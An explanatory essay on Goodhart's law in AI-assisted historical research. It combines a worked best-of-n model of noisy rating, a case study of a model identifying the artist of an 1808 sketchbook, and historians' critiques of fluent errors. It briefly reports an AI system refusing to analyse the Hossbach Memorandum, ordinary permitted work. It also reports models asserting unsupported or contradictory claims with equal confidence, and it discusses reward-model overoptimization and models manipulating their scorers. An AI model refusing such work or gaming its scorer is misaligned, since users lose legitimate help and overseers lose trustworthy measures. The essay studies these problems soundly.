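# When AI-Written History Is Plausible but Hard to Check: Goodhart's Law in Historical Research

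## What a historical claim asserts, and how a measure of success goes wrong

Historians make claims about the past and support them with surviving evidence, such as court papers, letters and account books. They can now get help from large language models ("models" from here on), AI systems that companies train to predict text. A model can answer questions, write arguments and, with the right tools, search for sources. A historian who asks one why a medieval abbey lost its lands gets a fluent explanation with references within a minute or so.

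A historian wants that explanation to offer historical insight, meaning a new claim that is true or well supported and that improves our understanding of some part of the past. Nobody can measure insight directly, so readers, peer reviewers and the companies that train models rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins such as a novelty rating, the polish of the prose or the number of footnotes. These proxies worked tolerably well while most people who wrote polished, heavily footnoted history had done the research. Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from economics, predicts that a proxy becomes less reliable once people or systems select for it. How much less reliable depends partly on how hard it is to catch a false claim, so it helps to consider what refuting a single claim would involve.

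### One claim, five levels

Suppose someone asks a model about the English food riots of 1766 and gets the answer that the grain riot at Aldercombe in Wiltshire broke out because the parish had cut its poor relief that summer, and that the price of wheat was only the trigger. The answer cites as evidence a magistrate's examination of a labourer, Thomas Pike. The parish, the riot and the document are invented for this example, but the setting is real. Poor harvests and heavy exports drove up grain prices in 1766, and rioting spread across England that autumn. Poor relief was the money or food that each parish gave its poor, paid for by a local tax and handed out by officials called overseers.

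The claim asserts five separate things.

1. *The source exists.* The county record office holds an examination of Thomas Pike from September 1766.
2. *It contains what the claim attributes to it.* Pike told the magistrate that the overseers had stopped his family's relief.
3. *The inference holds.* The cut in relief moved the crowd to riot.
4. *The interpretation beats its rivals.* Lost relief explains the riot better than hunger does, or anger at grain leaving the parish.
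5. *The result is new and matters.* No historian had said this before, and it changes how historians understand food riots.

Models sometimes cite archival documents that do not exist. The easiest way to find out is to look for the document in the record office's catalogue, which takes minutes if the catalogue is online. If the catalogue lists only bundles, checking requires a letter to an archivist.

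Reading the document takes longer, perhaps a day, because someone has to visit the reading room or pay for a scan and then work through an eighteenth-century clerk's handwriting. *Rural Workers and the Role of the Rural*, Griffin's article on food riots in the English countryside, draws on many papers of this kind. In one case from Yarm in Yorkshire, Ann Doughfoot and Ann Gibson, both married to farm labourers, stopped a wagon of wheat, declared that they wanted the corn "and would have it", and raised a crowd that carried off twenty-two bushels. The county court sent them to prison for six months, along with a weaver and a labourer. Up to this point the Aldercombe claim can be checked, because the document shows whether Pike complained to the magistrate about relief.

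It does not settle whether lost relief caused the riot. People under arrest say what may help them. Griffin presumes, for example, that two other Yorkshire rioters expressed regret for spilling eight bushels of wheat only to get a lighter sentence. To refute the inference, a historian would want the overseers' accounts, to see whether the parish cut relief at all and whether it did so before the riot. Accounts from neighbouring parishes would also help, because a dozen villages that lost relief and did not riot would be strong evidence against the claim. Checking all this would take weeks, and the records may not survive. Villages that did not riot are also hard to identify, because a village with no riot on record may still have had one. The historian Roger Wells, whom Griffin cites, called the record of rural food riots "hopelessly defective" because newspapers and courts often passed over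 small and peaceful ones.

Even an inference that survives all this can still be disputed. *EP Thompson's moral economy and legacy* (Kirk, 2025) recounts how historians have disagreed for more than half a century about what food riots were. In 1948 the American economist Walt Rostow published a "social tension chart" that treated popular protest as a direct response to hunger, unemployment and high prices. E. P. Thompson replied in 1971 that rioters were disciplined people enforcing an older code, the "moral economy", which put a community's need for bread at a fair price before a dealer's profit. John Bohstedt argued in 1983 that riots worked more like negotiation, and that the authorities often gave way because they valued social peace. In a 92-page answer in 1991, Thompson conceded that such bargains took place but insisted that much depended on the locality and the period. Bohstedt was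 still arguing his case in 2010.

All these writers could accept Pike's testimony word for word. Some of their disagreement is about which events to count. Bohstedt's sample included only crowds above a minimum size, and Griffin points out that many rural incidents would have been too small to qualify. At Holnest in Dorset, for instance, labouring people stopped a baker's cart, paid full price for the bread and went home. Other evidence fits several accounts. At Edenbridge in Kent, for example, a crowd demanded both cheaper flour and higher wages in the same four-hour protest.

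The claim that a result is new and important is even harder to refute, unless a reader remembers an earlier article with the same argument and can quickly show that the result isn't new. Failing to find such an article proves little. Whether a result is important depends on what historians currently believe. Griffin's argument that farm labourers often led food riots is striking because Bohstedt, Thompson and others had described these riots as the work of townspeople and industrial workers. If historians had already believed that farm labourers often led them, the same court papers might have merited only a footnote.

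There is no answer key for the interpretation or for the importance of the result. No archive holds a document that states which account of a riot is best, so a judge can only weigh the claim against other accounts and other people's judgement. Evidence still limits what can reasonably be said about meaning and importance, and an interpretation can fit the evidence so badly that everyone abandons it.

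Some parts of the claim take minutes to refute, others take a day or weeks, and the hardest can be argued over for longer than a career. The model writes all five parts in the same few seconds. A reviewer with forty such claims will not spend weeks on each and will instead judge them by how they look.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the difficulty of using statistics to control an economy, observed that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the popular version does not distinguish. In the paper's basic model, somebody cares about a goal but can see only a metric,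 and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on the metric. The damage depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the process selects or trains for a high score.

In **regressional** Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high score selects for both. An essay that wins a history prize out of two hundred entries is probably good, but its author was probably also lucky with the jury. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic of the four effects and unavoidable, because it occurs with every inexact metric.

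In the **extremal** form of Goodhart's law, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. One published example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. Detail in historical writing can fail as a metric in the same way. Among ordinary accounts of a parish riot, the more detailed one usually rests on more research. But the surviving evidence may consist of only a few examinations and a paragraph in a newspaper. An account that follows the crowd hour by hour and reports what its leaders were thinking has more detail than that evidence could supply, and the extra detail is invented.

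In the **causal** form, the metric and the goal rise together because of a third factor, and someone then raises only the metric. Good historical work has footnotes because its author spent months in archives, and that research also made the argument sound. Adding footnotes to a weak argument without doing the research leaves the argument weak.

The effect of padding an answer with citations depends on who is judging. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of how users rate models that search the web, found that people generally preferred answers with more citations. In its statistical model of those preferences, citations that supported the adjacent claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27, so an irrelevant citation helped an answer almost as much as a supporting one. Researchers seem less easily swayed by extra citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé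 and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two AI answers to a scientific question. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that spread its citations over a wider variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Four models that judged the same pairs favoured variety more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, though they could not open the sources. Padding meant to please those models would therefore widen the range of sources without adding more citations.

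Polished prose, like footnotes, has become a less reliable sign of good research, and on a larger scale. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before formal publication. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but with a worse chance among those that a detector flagged as AI-assisted. A plausible explanation is that complex prose no longer takes effort and command of the subject, but the evidence is correlational. The detector worked from abstracts, researchers chose for themselves whether to use models, and the data stop in June 2024, several generations of models ago. Publication is also only a proxy for quality, though the same reversal appeared in referees' scores from a machine learning conference.

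**Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, learns what the metric is and exploits it. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives a case from French colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty on rat tails, and rat-catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A forger who studies what experts look for in a medieval charter, and then supplies it, exploits historians' tests in much the same way. The better-known story in this literature is that a bounty on cobras in British India led people to farm them, though Manheim and Garrabrant say only that this "supposedly" happened. So many people may repeat the story partly because it fits the theory so neatly.

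### The best of a hundred claims

We can work out the regressional case in numbers. Let $V$ be the true insight of a claim, on a scale where the average claim has $V = 0$ and the variance is 1. A rater, who cannot see $V$, gives the claim a rating $R = V + e$, where the error $e$ is independent of $V$ and follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A model writes 100 claims and somebody keeps the highest-rated one. Machine learning researchers call this best-of-n selection, here with $n = 100$.

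This calculation uses the expected value of the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws as 5.015 standard deviations. The curve is symmetric, so the highest draw is on average half that distance, about 2.51 standard deviations, above the mean. A judge who could see insight directly would therefore pick a claim with $V$ of about 2.5 on average.

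The actual judge sees ratings, which have variance $1 + \sigma^2$, so the winner's rating is on average $2.51\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. A fraction $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of the variance in ratings comes from insight, so the winner's expected insight is this average times that fraction, or $2.51/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$.

| Standard deviation of error | Number of claims | Winner's expected rating | Winner's expected insight |
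|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing on insight itself) | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Selection still helps, because a claim picked at random would have an expected insight of zero, and even the noisier rater does better than that. The mistake is to believe that the winner is as good as its rating. With an error of standard deviation 2, four fifths of the winning rating is luck. Raising the number of claims from 10 to 100 adds 2.2 points to the winner's rating but only 0.4 to its insight, so the rating overstates insight more as selection gets harder. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved the general point for business decisions: someone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even when the estimates are unbiased. If a second rater's errors are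 independent of the first's, the claim that scored 5.6 will on average score 1.1 with the second rater.

Studies of peer review suggest that errors this large are realistic. The fraction $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ is also the expected agreement between two raters with independent errors, which is 0.50 in the milder case and 0.20 in the noisier one. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies and found a mean agreement of 0.34, between those two values. At that level, the highest-rated of a hundred claims would have a rating of about 4.3 and an expected insight of about 1.5. Scientists are also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, with a reliability of 0.59.

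None of these figures comes from historical research, and they probably make the situation look better than it is. Agreement between raters shows that they respond to something in common. The calculation assumes they are responding to insight, but raters who all enjoy confident prose will also agree with each other.

Assuming that rating errors follow a bell curve is also optimistic. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law, in which high ratings overstate the goal but higher-rated claims still tend to be better. If very large errors are common enough (technically, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), higher-rated claims tend to be worse among the top scores. Errors in rating historical claims could plausibly have such a tail, because most are small but one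 exciting, unchecked quotation can lift a worthless claim above every sound one.

### Where selection enters AI-assisted research

Few historians sit down and rank a hundred machine-written claims, but selection of this sort happens at several points before a claim reaches print.

The problem begins in training, because companies adjust their models towards the answers that human judges prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to show how this can go wrong. Suppose informative answers tend to be long. The automatic scorer that stands in for the human judges may then learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores gives longer answers that are no better.

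Users also select among a model's answers. A historian who dislikes the model's first explanation of the Aldercombe riot may ask again and keep the tenth attempt. This is best-of-ten selection on the historian's own taste, and a reader who sees the tenth explanation in an article can't know about the other nine. The table probably understates the effect, because the attempts are not independent. The model can use the historian's objections to move each new draft closer to what the historian already thought. The historian's reason for rejecting a draft matters a lot. Rejecting one because the cited source doesn't support it is good practice, and selects for something much closer to insight.

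Some research systems automate this step. Zhang's team built one that wrote 100 research ideas for each scientist, had a model score them, and gave the scientist the top six to rate. The team then tuned the model to match the scientists' ratings and had it choose again from the same 100 ideas. The new choices scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but each scientist had also re-rated one unchanged idea written by a human, and ratings of that idea had risen by 0.44. The uncorrected increase was therefore misleading as a measure of improvement. After correcting for the rise, Zhang and colleagues found no gain (the change was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45), though a modest real improvement remains possible.

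Editors make the last selection. They have limited space and reasonably prefer work that says something new, so surprising claims have an advantage, and some claims are surprising because they are wrong. The pool of submissions is also growing, which means a larger $n$ for an editor with a fixed number of pages. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that researchers who adopted language models then posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository, than similar researchers who did not. The largest increase was in the Social Science Research Network, which includes work in the humanities.

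Several rounds of selection would do less harm if the judges made different mistakes, because later judges would catch some of the errors that earlier ones missed. If the people who rated the training data, the historian using the AI and the journal's editor all favor the same confident tone, their combined approval is little more reliable than the approval of one of them.

### Selection and deception

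Even if all hundred claims in the best-of-100 calculation were honest attempts and the rater were conscientious, the winner would still fall about 4.5 points short of its rating with the larger error. Deception in the ordinary sense requires an agent who wants others to believe something the agent thinks is false. Manheim and Garrabrant's categories separate deception from shortfalls that arise without it. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection. Causal effects require someone to intervene, possibly in good faith, like a student who adds footnotes after noticing that good essays have them. Only the adversarial variant requires a second agent with different goals, such as the rat-catchers of Hanoi, who knew what they were doing.

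Even a model with no intentions of any kind will produce claims that look much better than they are if it is sampled often enough and a noisy judge filters the results. People who worry about AI-written history often ask whether the model is trying to mislead them, but learning that it isn't would not make the Aldercombe claim any more likely to be true.

The distinction also affects which precautions work. Against plain selection, it helps to ask how many drafts there were, discount the winner's rating accordingly, and get a second opinion from someone whose tastes differ from the first judge's. An adversary can defeat the second opinion by learning what that person likes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects out of its results because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their scorer deliberately, and warned that the results might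 not hold once models could. That judgement was about the models of 2022 and doesn't show that the models of 2026 are equally harmless. Checking whether Pike's examination exists, and what he told the magistrate, works in either case because the document in the record office is the same whatever produced the claim.

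## The view that AI can make historical discoveries that others can check

In the experience of some historians who have tried AI models on their own material, a model can now discover something about the past that is not in the literature and point to a document that would show whether it is right. They think the worry that models only produce plausible nonsense is out of date. If they are right, readers can check a claim against the document instead of judging it by its prose or the number of its footnotes. The best evidence for this view is a test published in November 2026 by Mark Humphries, a historian of the fur trade at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario. In the nearly two years before the test, historians had found the models useful for steadily harder work.

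### Transcriptions, summaries and leads

In January 2025 Benjamin Breen, a historian at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tried several leading AI models on tasks from his own research. *The leading AI models are now very good historians* (Willison, 2025), a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that the models could transcribe and translate sixteenth-century Italian handwriting and medical recipes from Mexico in the 1770s. OpenAI's o1 also made useful suggestions about some passages in which the philosopher William James mentioned the statisticians Francis Galton and Karl Pearson. When Breen then asked it for the most innovative arguments it could build from his sources, its ideas were "high level and well-informed, but predictable", much like those of a class of graduate students.

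Breen had supplied the documents himself, so the model could not have invented them. Reason magazine quoted his modest conclusion that a historian should treat the model as "a kind of polymathic research assistant to supply you with leads". A bad lead wastes only an afternoon, because the historian checks it before publishing anything that depends on it.

By the end of that year, the models were finding sources themselves. In *Generative AI and History in 2025*, Cameron Blevins (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for an essay on how historians have written about the American state in the American West, his own field. The model searched the web for six minutes and returned 7,000 words. Blevins found no glaring mistakes or invented references, both of which he would have expected a year earlier, and thought the essay was in some respects better than any he had written as a doctoral student. The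 model tended to cite scholarship indirectly. For one article by the historian William Novak, it cited a blog post that excerpted another post, which summarised a published discussion of the article. Blevins attributed this to paywalls. He also noted that the essay compiled existing scholarship and contained no new research.

Blevins argues that historians should stop dismissing the models as "autocomplete on steroids" because the description no longer fits what they can do. But in the same post, he also accuses AI companies of harming learning and using creative work without consent, and complains that cheap machine-made history videos are flooding YouTube.

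His best example comes from Humphries, who gave Google's Gemini 3 the 1758 ledger of a merchant in Albany, New York. One entry records a loaf of sugar and the figures "145 @1/4 0 19 1". The price is one shilling and fourpence, or 16 pence, and the total is nineteen shillings and a penny, or 229 pence. The entry gives no unit for the 145. If it meant 145 pounds of sugar, the total would be more than nine pounds sterling. Gemini read the figure as 14 pounds 5 ounces. At 16 pence a pound, 14 pounds cost 224 pence and 5 ounces cost another 5, which makes 229. Anyone who knows that a pound has 16 ounces can check the sum, whether or not Gemini understood the entry.

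In the autumn of 2026 Humphries gave GPT-6.2 Astra, a new model from OpenAI, an 8,002-row transcription of the same merchant's records. Over a few hours the model compared it with 353 page images and used the quantities, prices and totals to find and correct mistakes. Two slightly older models had done the job less thoroughly. This check works because the merchant added up his own accounts. It catches a misread price but not a misread surname, because names don't affect the totals.

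### The sketchbook at Yale

Humphries then looked for a task he expected the model to fail. In 2022 he had come across an anonymous sketchbook in the catalogue of Yale University's Beinecke Library, which had bought it from an antiquarian bookseller two years earlier. The artist began the book in March 1808 with a view of the Newfoundland shore from a passing ship. The next drawings show people, churches and fortifications in Lower Canada, now Quebec, and later ones follow a journey from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Of the 84 pages, 34 have drawings or watercolours. Most of these have short captions in an unusual hand, with long-tailed d's that loop back around the word, but only three have dates. The sketchbook is valuable because it shows several places around the Great Lakes that did not survive the next few years. Humphries had spent many hours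 trying to identify the artist, without success.

Humphries (2026) writes in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that the model needed 22 minutes and very little prompting. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes the steps.

Thousands of people travelled that route in the early nineteenth century, so the model had to find someone whose movements fitted the few dates in the sketchbook. It found a candidate in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a fur trader in Montreal. In his entry for 6 June 1808, Frobisher wrote that the vicomte de Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. Chabot (Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot) was a French aristocrat who had served in the British army and spent part of that year in Canada. The sketchbook's drawing of Chaudière Falls, at what is now Ottawa, is dated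 8 June, two days after Frobisher's entry.

The model also found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by the historian Juliette Reboul, which mentioned that Chabot had kept a diary of his journey. The diary was not online, but Cleveland State University had copies on microfilm in the Lafayette Collection. The model named Chabot as the probable artist and predicted that the diary, which it had not read, would prove it.

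Humphries ordered copies and received about 162 handwritten pages. The dates, places and writing matched those in the sketchbook. In the entry for 18 June, Chabot recorded his arrival at Fort St. Joseph, a British post on Lake Huron, and wrote "I made a sketch". He then described the view of the fort that appears on one of the sketchbook's pages.

Humphries considers Chabot's diary a major find in its own right because it describes Canada and the fur trade in detail. Reboul had already cited the diary, but nobody had published its connection to Yale's sketchbook.

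### A right answer without the diary

Humphries repeated the experiment with Fable 5.2, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. After about 35 minutes it also named Chabot, but it did not find the diary.

If he had used only Fable 5.2, he would have had the right answer but no good way to tell that it was right. If the model's case rested on Frobisher's entry, he could have confirmed that the entry existed and that its date fitted. But Frobisher named three travellers, who presumably had others to paddle for them, and all of them would have passed Chaudière Falls at about the same time. The view of Newfoundland favours Chabot, since it suggests that the painter had just crossed the Atlantic, and a visiting aristocrat seems more likely than a busy fur trader to have filled a book with watercolours. A careful evaluator might have called the attribution promising, but the evidence would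 not have justified putting it in a catalogue.

To estimate roughly how much the diary added, suppose the evaluator thought beforehand that Chabot was as likely as not to be the artist. An entry like the one for 18 June might be twenty times as likely if Chabot made the drawings as if a companion did, allowing for the chance that two people in the party sketched the fort. Matching handwriting might be ten times as likely if he did. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, even odds become 200 to 1, or a probability of about 99.5%. These figures are guesses, but the evaluator could make them much less favourable and still end up confident.

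The handwriting evidence deserves the most caution. According to GeekWeek's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026), the two hands looked identical to Humphries, who said he was no expert. He also knew whose writing it was supposed to be. A specialist could compare the captions with samples from Chabot and several of his contemporaries without knowing who wrote each sample. The entry for 18 June depends much less on expertise in handwriting.

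The prediction also came before Humphries saw the diary, so the diary could have contradicted it. Chabot might have been in Quebec City that week, or might have had handwriting nothing like the captions. The diary is held-out evidence, meaning evidence that the model could not have seen when it made its claim. Selection for plausible answers could have improved the argument for Chabot, but it couldn't have changed the contents of the microfilmed diary.

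The model's style would have been a poor guide to its accuracy. Humphries found that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes wrote in riddles that looked wrong at first but turned out to be technically correct, especially when it had to answer from incomplete evidence. He suspects that this comes from training for tasks such as mathematical proof. A judge who marked these answers on clarity would have marked them too low, whereas most critics worry that judging by style will produce marks that are too high.

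### The researchers who already knew

After the post appeared, Humphries heard from Abe Zettek, the curator of Fort William Historical Park, a museum in Ontario. In the sequel, *The Implications of Fast History* (December 2026), Humphries reports that Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier while preparing an exhibit. Zettek later found the diary too. They had shown their work only to museum visitors and had not published it or put it online. Patterson knew the pictures of the period well. The park's *A Chronology through Art* announces an exhibition he curated in 2023 and 2024, with 45 works by 18 artists showing the fort and its surroundings.

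Humphries had unwittingly started their search. In December 2022 he told Parks Canada, the agency that runs the site of Fort St. Joseph, about the drawing of the fort, and he sent a copy the next month. A historian at the fort passed it on. Humphries heard nothing more and assumed the matter had ended. The museum researchers and the model therefore got the question from the same person but reached the answer separately.

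That agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 search much the same web, and the same page could mislead both. Zettek and Patterson are professionals who had been working on the problem for their own reasons. They followed what Humphries calls a remarkably similar process, so they may well have relied on some of the same documents, and an error in Frobisher's diary could have misled everyone. But both investigations ended at Chabot's diary, which is a separate record of the journey.

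The sequel is also relevant to contamination, the possibility that the answer was already in the model's training data. If the model had read "Chabot" on a museum's website, it could simply have repeated it and then looked for support. This is unlikely, because Zettek and Patterson had put nothing online. A visitor might still have posted a photograph of a label, but nobody has reported such a photograph.

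The news that two people had already done the same work weakened two of the larger claims for the test. Humphries had written in his first post that a human would be unlikely to replicate what the model did. A day later he was more careful in an interview with Business Insider, which 凤凰网's *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026) relayed in Chinese. He said a person could do the same work, but would have to check hundreds of names one by one and probably wouldn't want to spend years on it.

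The attribution was also less new than it looked. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had praised the model for solving a major historical mystery, and a search for earlier work would have found nothing to contradict him. Humphries wrote the sequel partly to credit Zettek and Patterson.

He now puts more weight on speed. The difference is real, but comparing 22 minutes with a few years exaggerates it, because Zettek and Patterson were also running a museum. The 22 minutes exclude the time Humphries himself spent ordering the microfilm copies, reading the diary and comparing the handwriting.

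### Whether attribution is typical of historical work

Several readers told Humphries that identifying an artist is not typical historical work. Such a question has one correct answer and a limited number of candidates, and a single document can nearly settle it. The Aldercombe riot is different, because historians could accept Thomas Pike's testimony and still disagree about why the crowd gathered.

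Humphries called this an important criticism. He had looked for an obscure but bounded problem with no solution online, because otherwise he could not have told whether the model had succeeded. In his first post he conceded that the example was narrow but said it was "representative of the historical research process as a whole", because the model had read sources, formed a hypothesis from limited evidence and argued for it, as historians do whatever their subject. In the sequel he added that two historians had worked on the same problem as part of their jobs, so it must be typical of at least one kind of historical work.

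That answers anyone who thinks attribution isn't real history, but it doesn't show that success at attribution carries over to interpretation. The early steps may be the same, but in the sketchbook case a document could correct the model at the end, and many interpretations have no such document. The evidence from 2025 doesn't settle the question either. Breen found the model's boldest interpretations predictable, and Blevins had asked for a survey of other people's interpretations. Both were judging models that are now well out of date, so their results don't show that current models lack originality, and the sketchbook case wasn't a test of originality.

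Humphries also compares history with mathematics and programming. When AI first solved one of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many mathematicians said that professionals didn't work on problems of that kind. Software engineers said that models would only ever write routine code. Harder results soon followed in both fields, and the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was resolved in November 2026. Humphries thinks that historians who dismiss the sketchbook may be making the same mistake, though he accepts that AI may not make the same progress in history.

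The comparison with mathematics is a good reason not to treat today's limits as permanent. It is weaker as a forecast for interpretive history, because mathematical proofs can be checked almost perfectly. A program called Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep only one that works. In the best-of-100 calculation, this means the error in the rating is close to zero, and more attempts bring more real successes. Historians can check whether a ledger adds up in a similar way, and can use a diary to confirm an attribution a little less reliably. But a new account of why people rioted has to be judged by other historians, who disagree with one another.

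Mathematicians can also accept a result before they understand it. Humphries notes that Lean can verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though human experts do not yet understand it. But an account of the food riots that no historian could follow would be of little use, because its purpose is to help someone understand the riots better.

A better reply from those who think the models capable is that interpretations depend on many bounded questions, such as whether and when the Aldercombe overseers cut relief. A model that can correct an 8,002-row transcription in a few hours might answer many of these questions quickly, at least where somebody has photographed the records. The answers would not settle the argument between Thompson and Bohstedt, but they could eliminate many weaker explanations before anyone had to argue about them. Most discussion of AI-written history concentrates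 on how easy it has become to produce claims, but that is less of a problem if refuting them also becomes much easier.

### One success

The sketchbook shows that a model can do this kind of research, but not how often it would succeed. If a model solved only one such problem in twenty and a hundred historians each gave it one problem, about five of them would still have a remarkable success to report. Humphries says he meant his results to be informative whichever way they came out, and there is no reason to doubt him. But a failure would probably have drawn less attention, because Brockman was unlikely to repost the news that GPT-6.2 Astra had failed to identify an obscure artist.

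Humphries does have wider experience with the model. He called its results remarkably reliable, and the work behind its odd prose "always sound". His judgement deserves some weight because he is a specialist who checks what he is given, but it rests on about a month of use, and he did not publish a tally of successes and failures. He was also more guarded in the interview, where he said that he was more ambivalent about AI than people imagine, that he would not use it to write, and that he had wanted to point out one thing the model could do.

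The most useful figure for a historian deciding whether to trust the next attribution would be the share of confident attributions that name the wrong artist, but nobody has published it. Until somebody does, an attribution without a document like Chabot's diary is hard to use, because a wrong name with a plausible itinerary would look much like the right name that Fable 5.2 produced.

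## The view that fluent answers hide errors only specialists can see

Humphries could test the model's answer because he knew the fur trade, had studied the sketchbook for years and was willing to order a microfilmed diary. Most people who ask a model about the past know far less about their subject. Some historians and philosophers think these users are easily misled, because a wrong answer comes in the same confident prose as a right one and gives them no reason to check it.

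### Four answers about a children's book

*Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom") is an antisemitic German children's book from 1938. A historian of the period wants to know exactly when it came out, because Germany annexed Austria that March, an international conference on refugees met at Evian in July, and the November pogrom followed. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for the date.

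The first answer named Julius Streicher as the author. Streicher published the book, but Ernst Hiemer wrote it. When Waddington pointed this out, ChatGPT corrected itself and added that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had mentioned the book in his diary. She checked the diary and found the entry. In a later session, ChatGPT said Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it linked to a supposedly scholarly resource that was actually a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr.

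All four answers sounded equally sure. Waddington, who teaches at the University of Leeds, caught the errors because she already knew the material. She writes that "the failures are visible only to the people who least need the tool," and she thinks a student might have caught none of them.

This view is slightly too strong. Anyone could have corrected the author's name in a minute with a library catalogue. Anyone who asked about Goebbels twice would have seen that one of the answers was wrong, and anyone who read the preface could have become suspicious of the edition. But Waddington had a reason to check that a student would have lacked.

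Specialists may also need AI no less than other people do. Waddington's experience suggests that they gain a great deal from it because they can discard its mistakes. In two and a half years of using AI for research, she has built archival databases in days instead of months, and it has led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she did not know existed.

### What nobody thinks to check

Waddington has collected failures from seven AI systems. Some are errors, as when Google's Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and supplied a plausible context. Others are refusals, as when one system replied that it lacked the capacity to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of Hitler's war plans that undergraduates have read for decades.

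Omissions are harder to notice. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practices, which mainstream environmental research covers extensively, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. The models supplied the missing material as soon as she asked about it, but a reader who doesn't know it is missing won't ask. The first four checks on the Aldercombe claim would not help, because each starts from something the answer asserts. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) reports that omission is also the typical error when a model transcribes prison registers from colonial Havana.

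Sometimes even a specialist would miss the error. In History Workshop's *Artificial Intelligence*, a historian of Tudor England describes giving Microsoft's Copilot a spreadsheet of royal licences that let their holders keep extra retainers. Along with some correct totals, Copilot wrote that Edward VI's licences had favoured Protestant reformers and Mary's had gone to Catholic loyalists. The spreadsheet did not record anyone's religion, so this was not a finding from the licences. It may still be true, since Edward's government was Protestant and Mary's was Catholic. Another Tudor historian would probably have accepted it because it fits what Tudor historians already believe, and only someone who knew the spreadsheet could see that Copilot had added it.

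A research group at UCLA calls this kind of writing "history as vibe". In its essay in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), the group grants that models often describe well-documented events accurately, but objects that they also smooth over contradictions, avoid politically charged words and find uplifting lessons in atrocities. The group warns of what will happen if vibe becomes the main measure of success. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, with the feel of authority as the proxy.

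In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that the company's AI assistant successfully completed 85% of the tasks they associated with historians. Campbell (2025), in *The Historian in the Age of AI*, points out that a task counted as successful if the user gave it a thumbs-up or, where the user gave no rating, if another model classified it as completed. Neither measure tested whether the history was accurate, and a user might well approve of a false account that matched their politics.

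### How an archive assistant composes an answer

One remedy, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to make the model answer from real documents and cite them. Several archives now offer assistants that work this way. Delépine (2025) explains how the European Parliament's assistant, Archibot, does it in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*.

The software cuts each document into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. It converts each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When somebody asks a question, it finds the 10 best matches by keyword and the 20 best by meaning. It ranks these 30 again and keeps at most eight, dropping any whose score is too far below the best one. Anthropic's model Claude then writes an answer from the remaining passages. Delépine, who works at the Parliament, says this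 avoids invented answers.

In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, the historian Finola Finn and the philosopher Donal Khosrowi raise a different worry. They welcome these assistants as a way to find documents, but object when archives also present them as a way to find out what happened. Luxembourg's national library, for example, suggests asking its assistant to summarise the events of 1 January 1944. The European Parliament promises users of its archive site that they can "chat directly with the Archive's documents". One admirer of the Parliament's assistant, Archibot, wrote on LinkedIn that history was at last available without filters or opinions.

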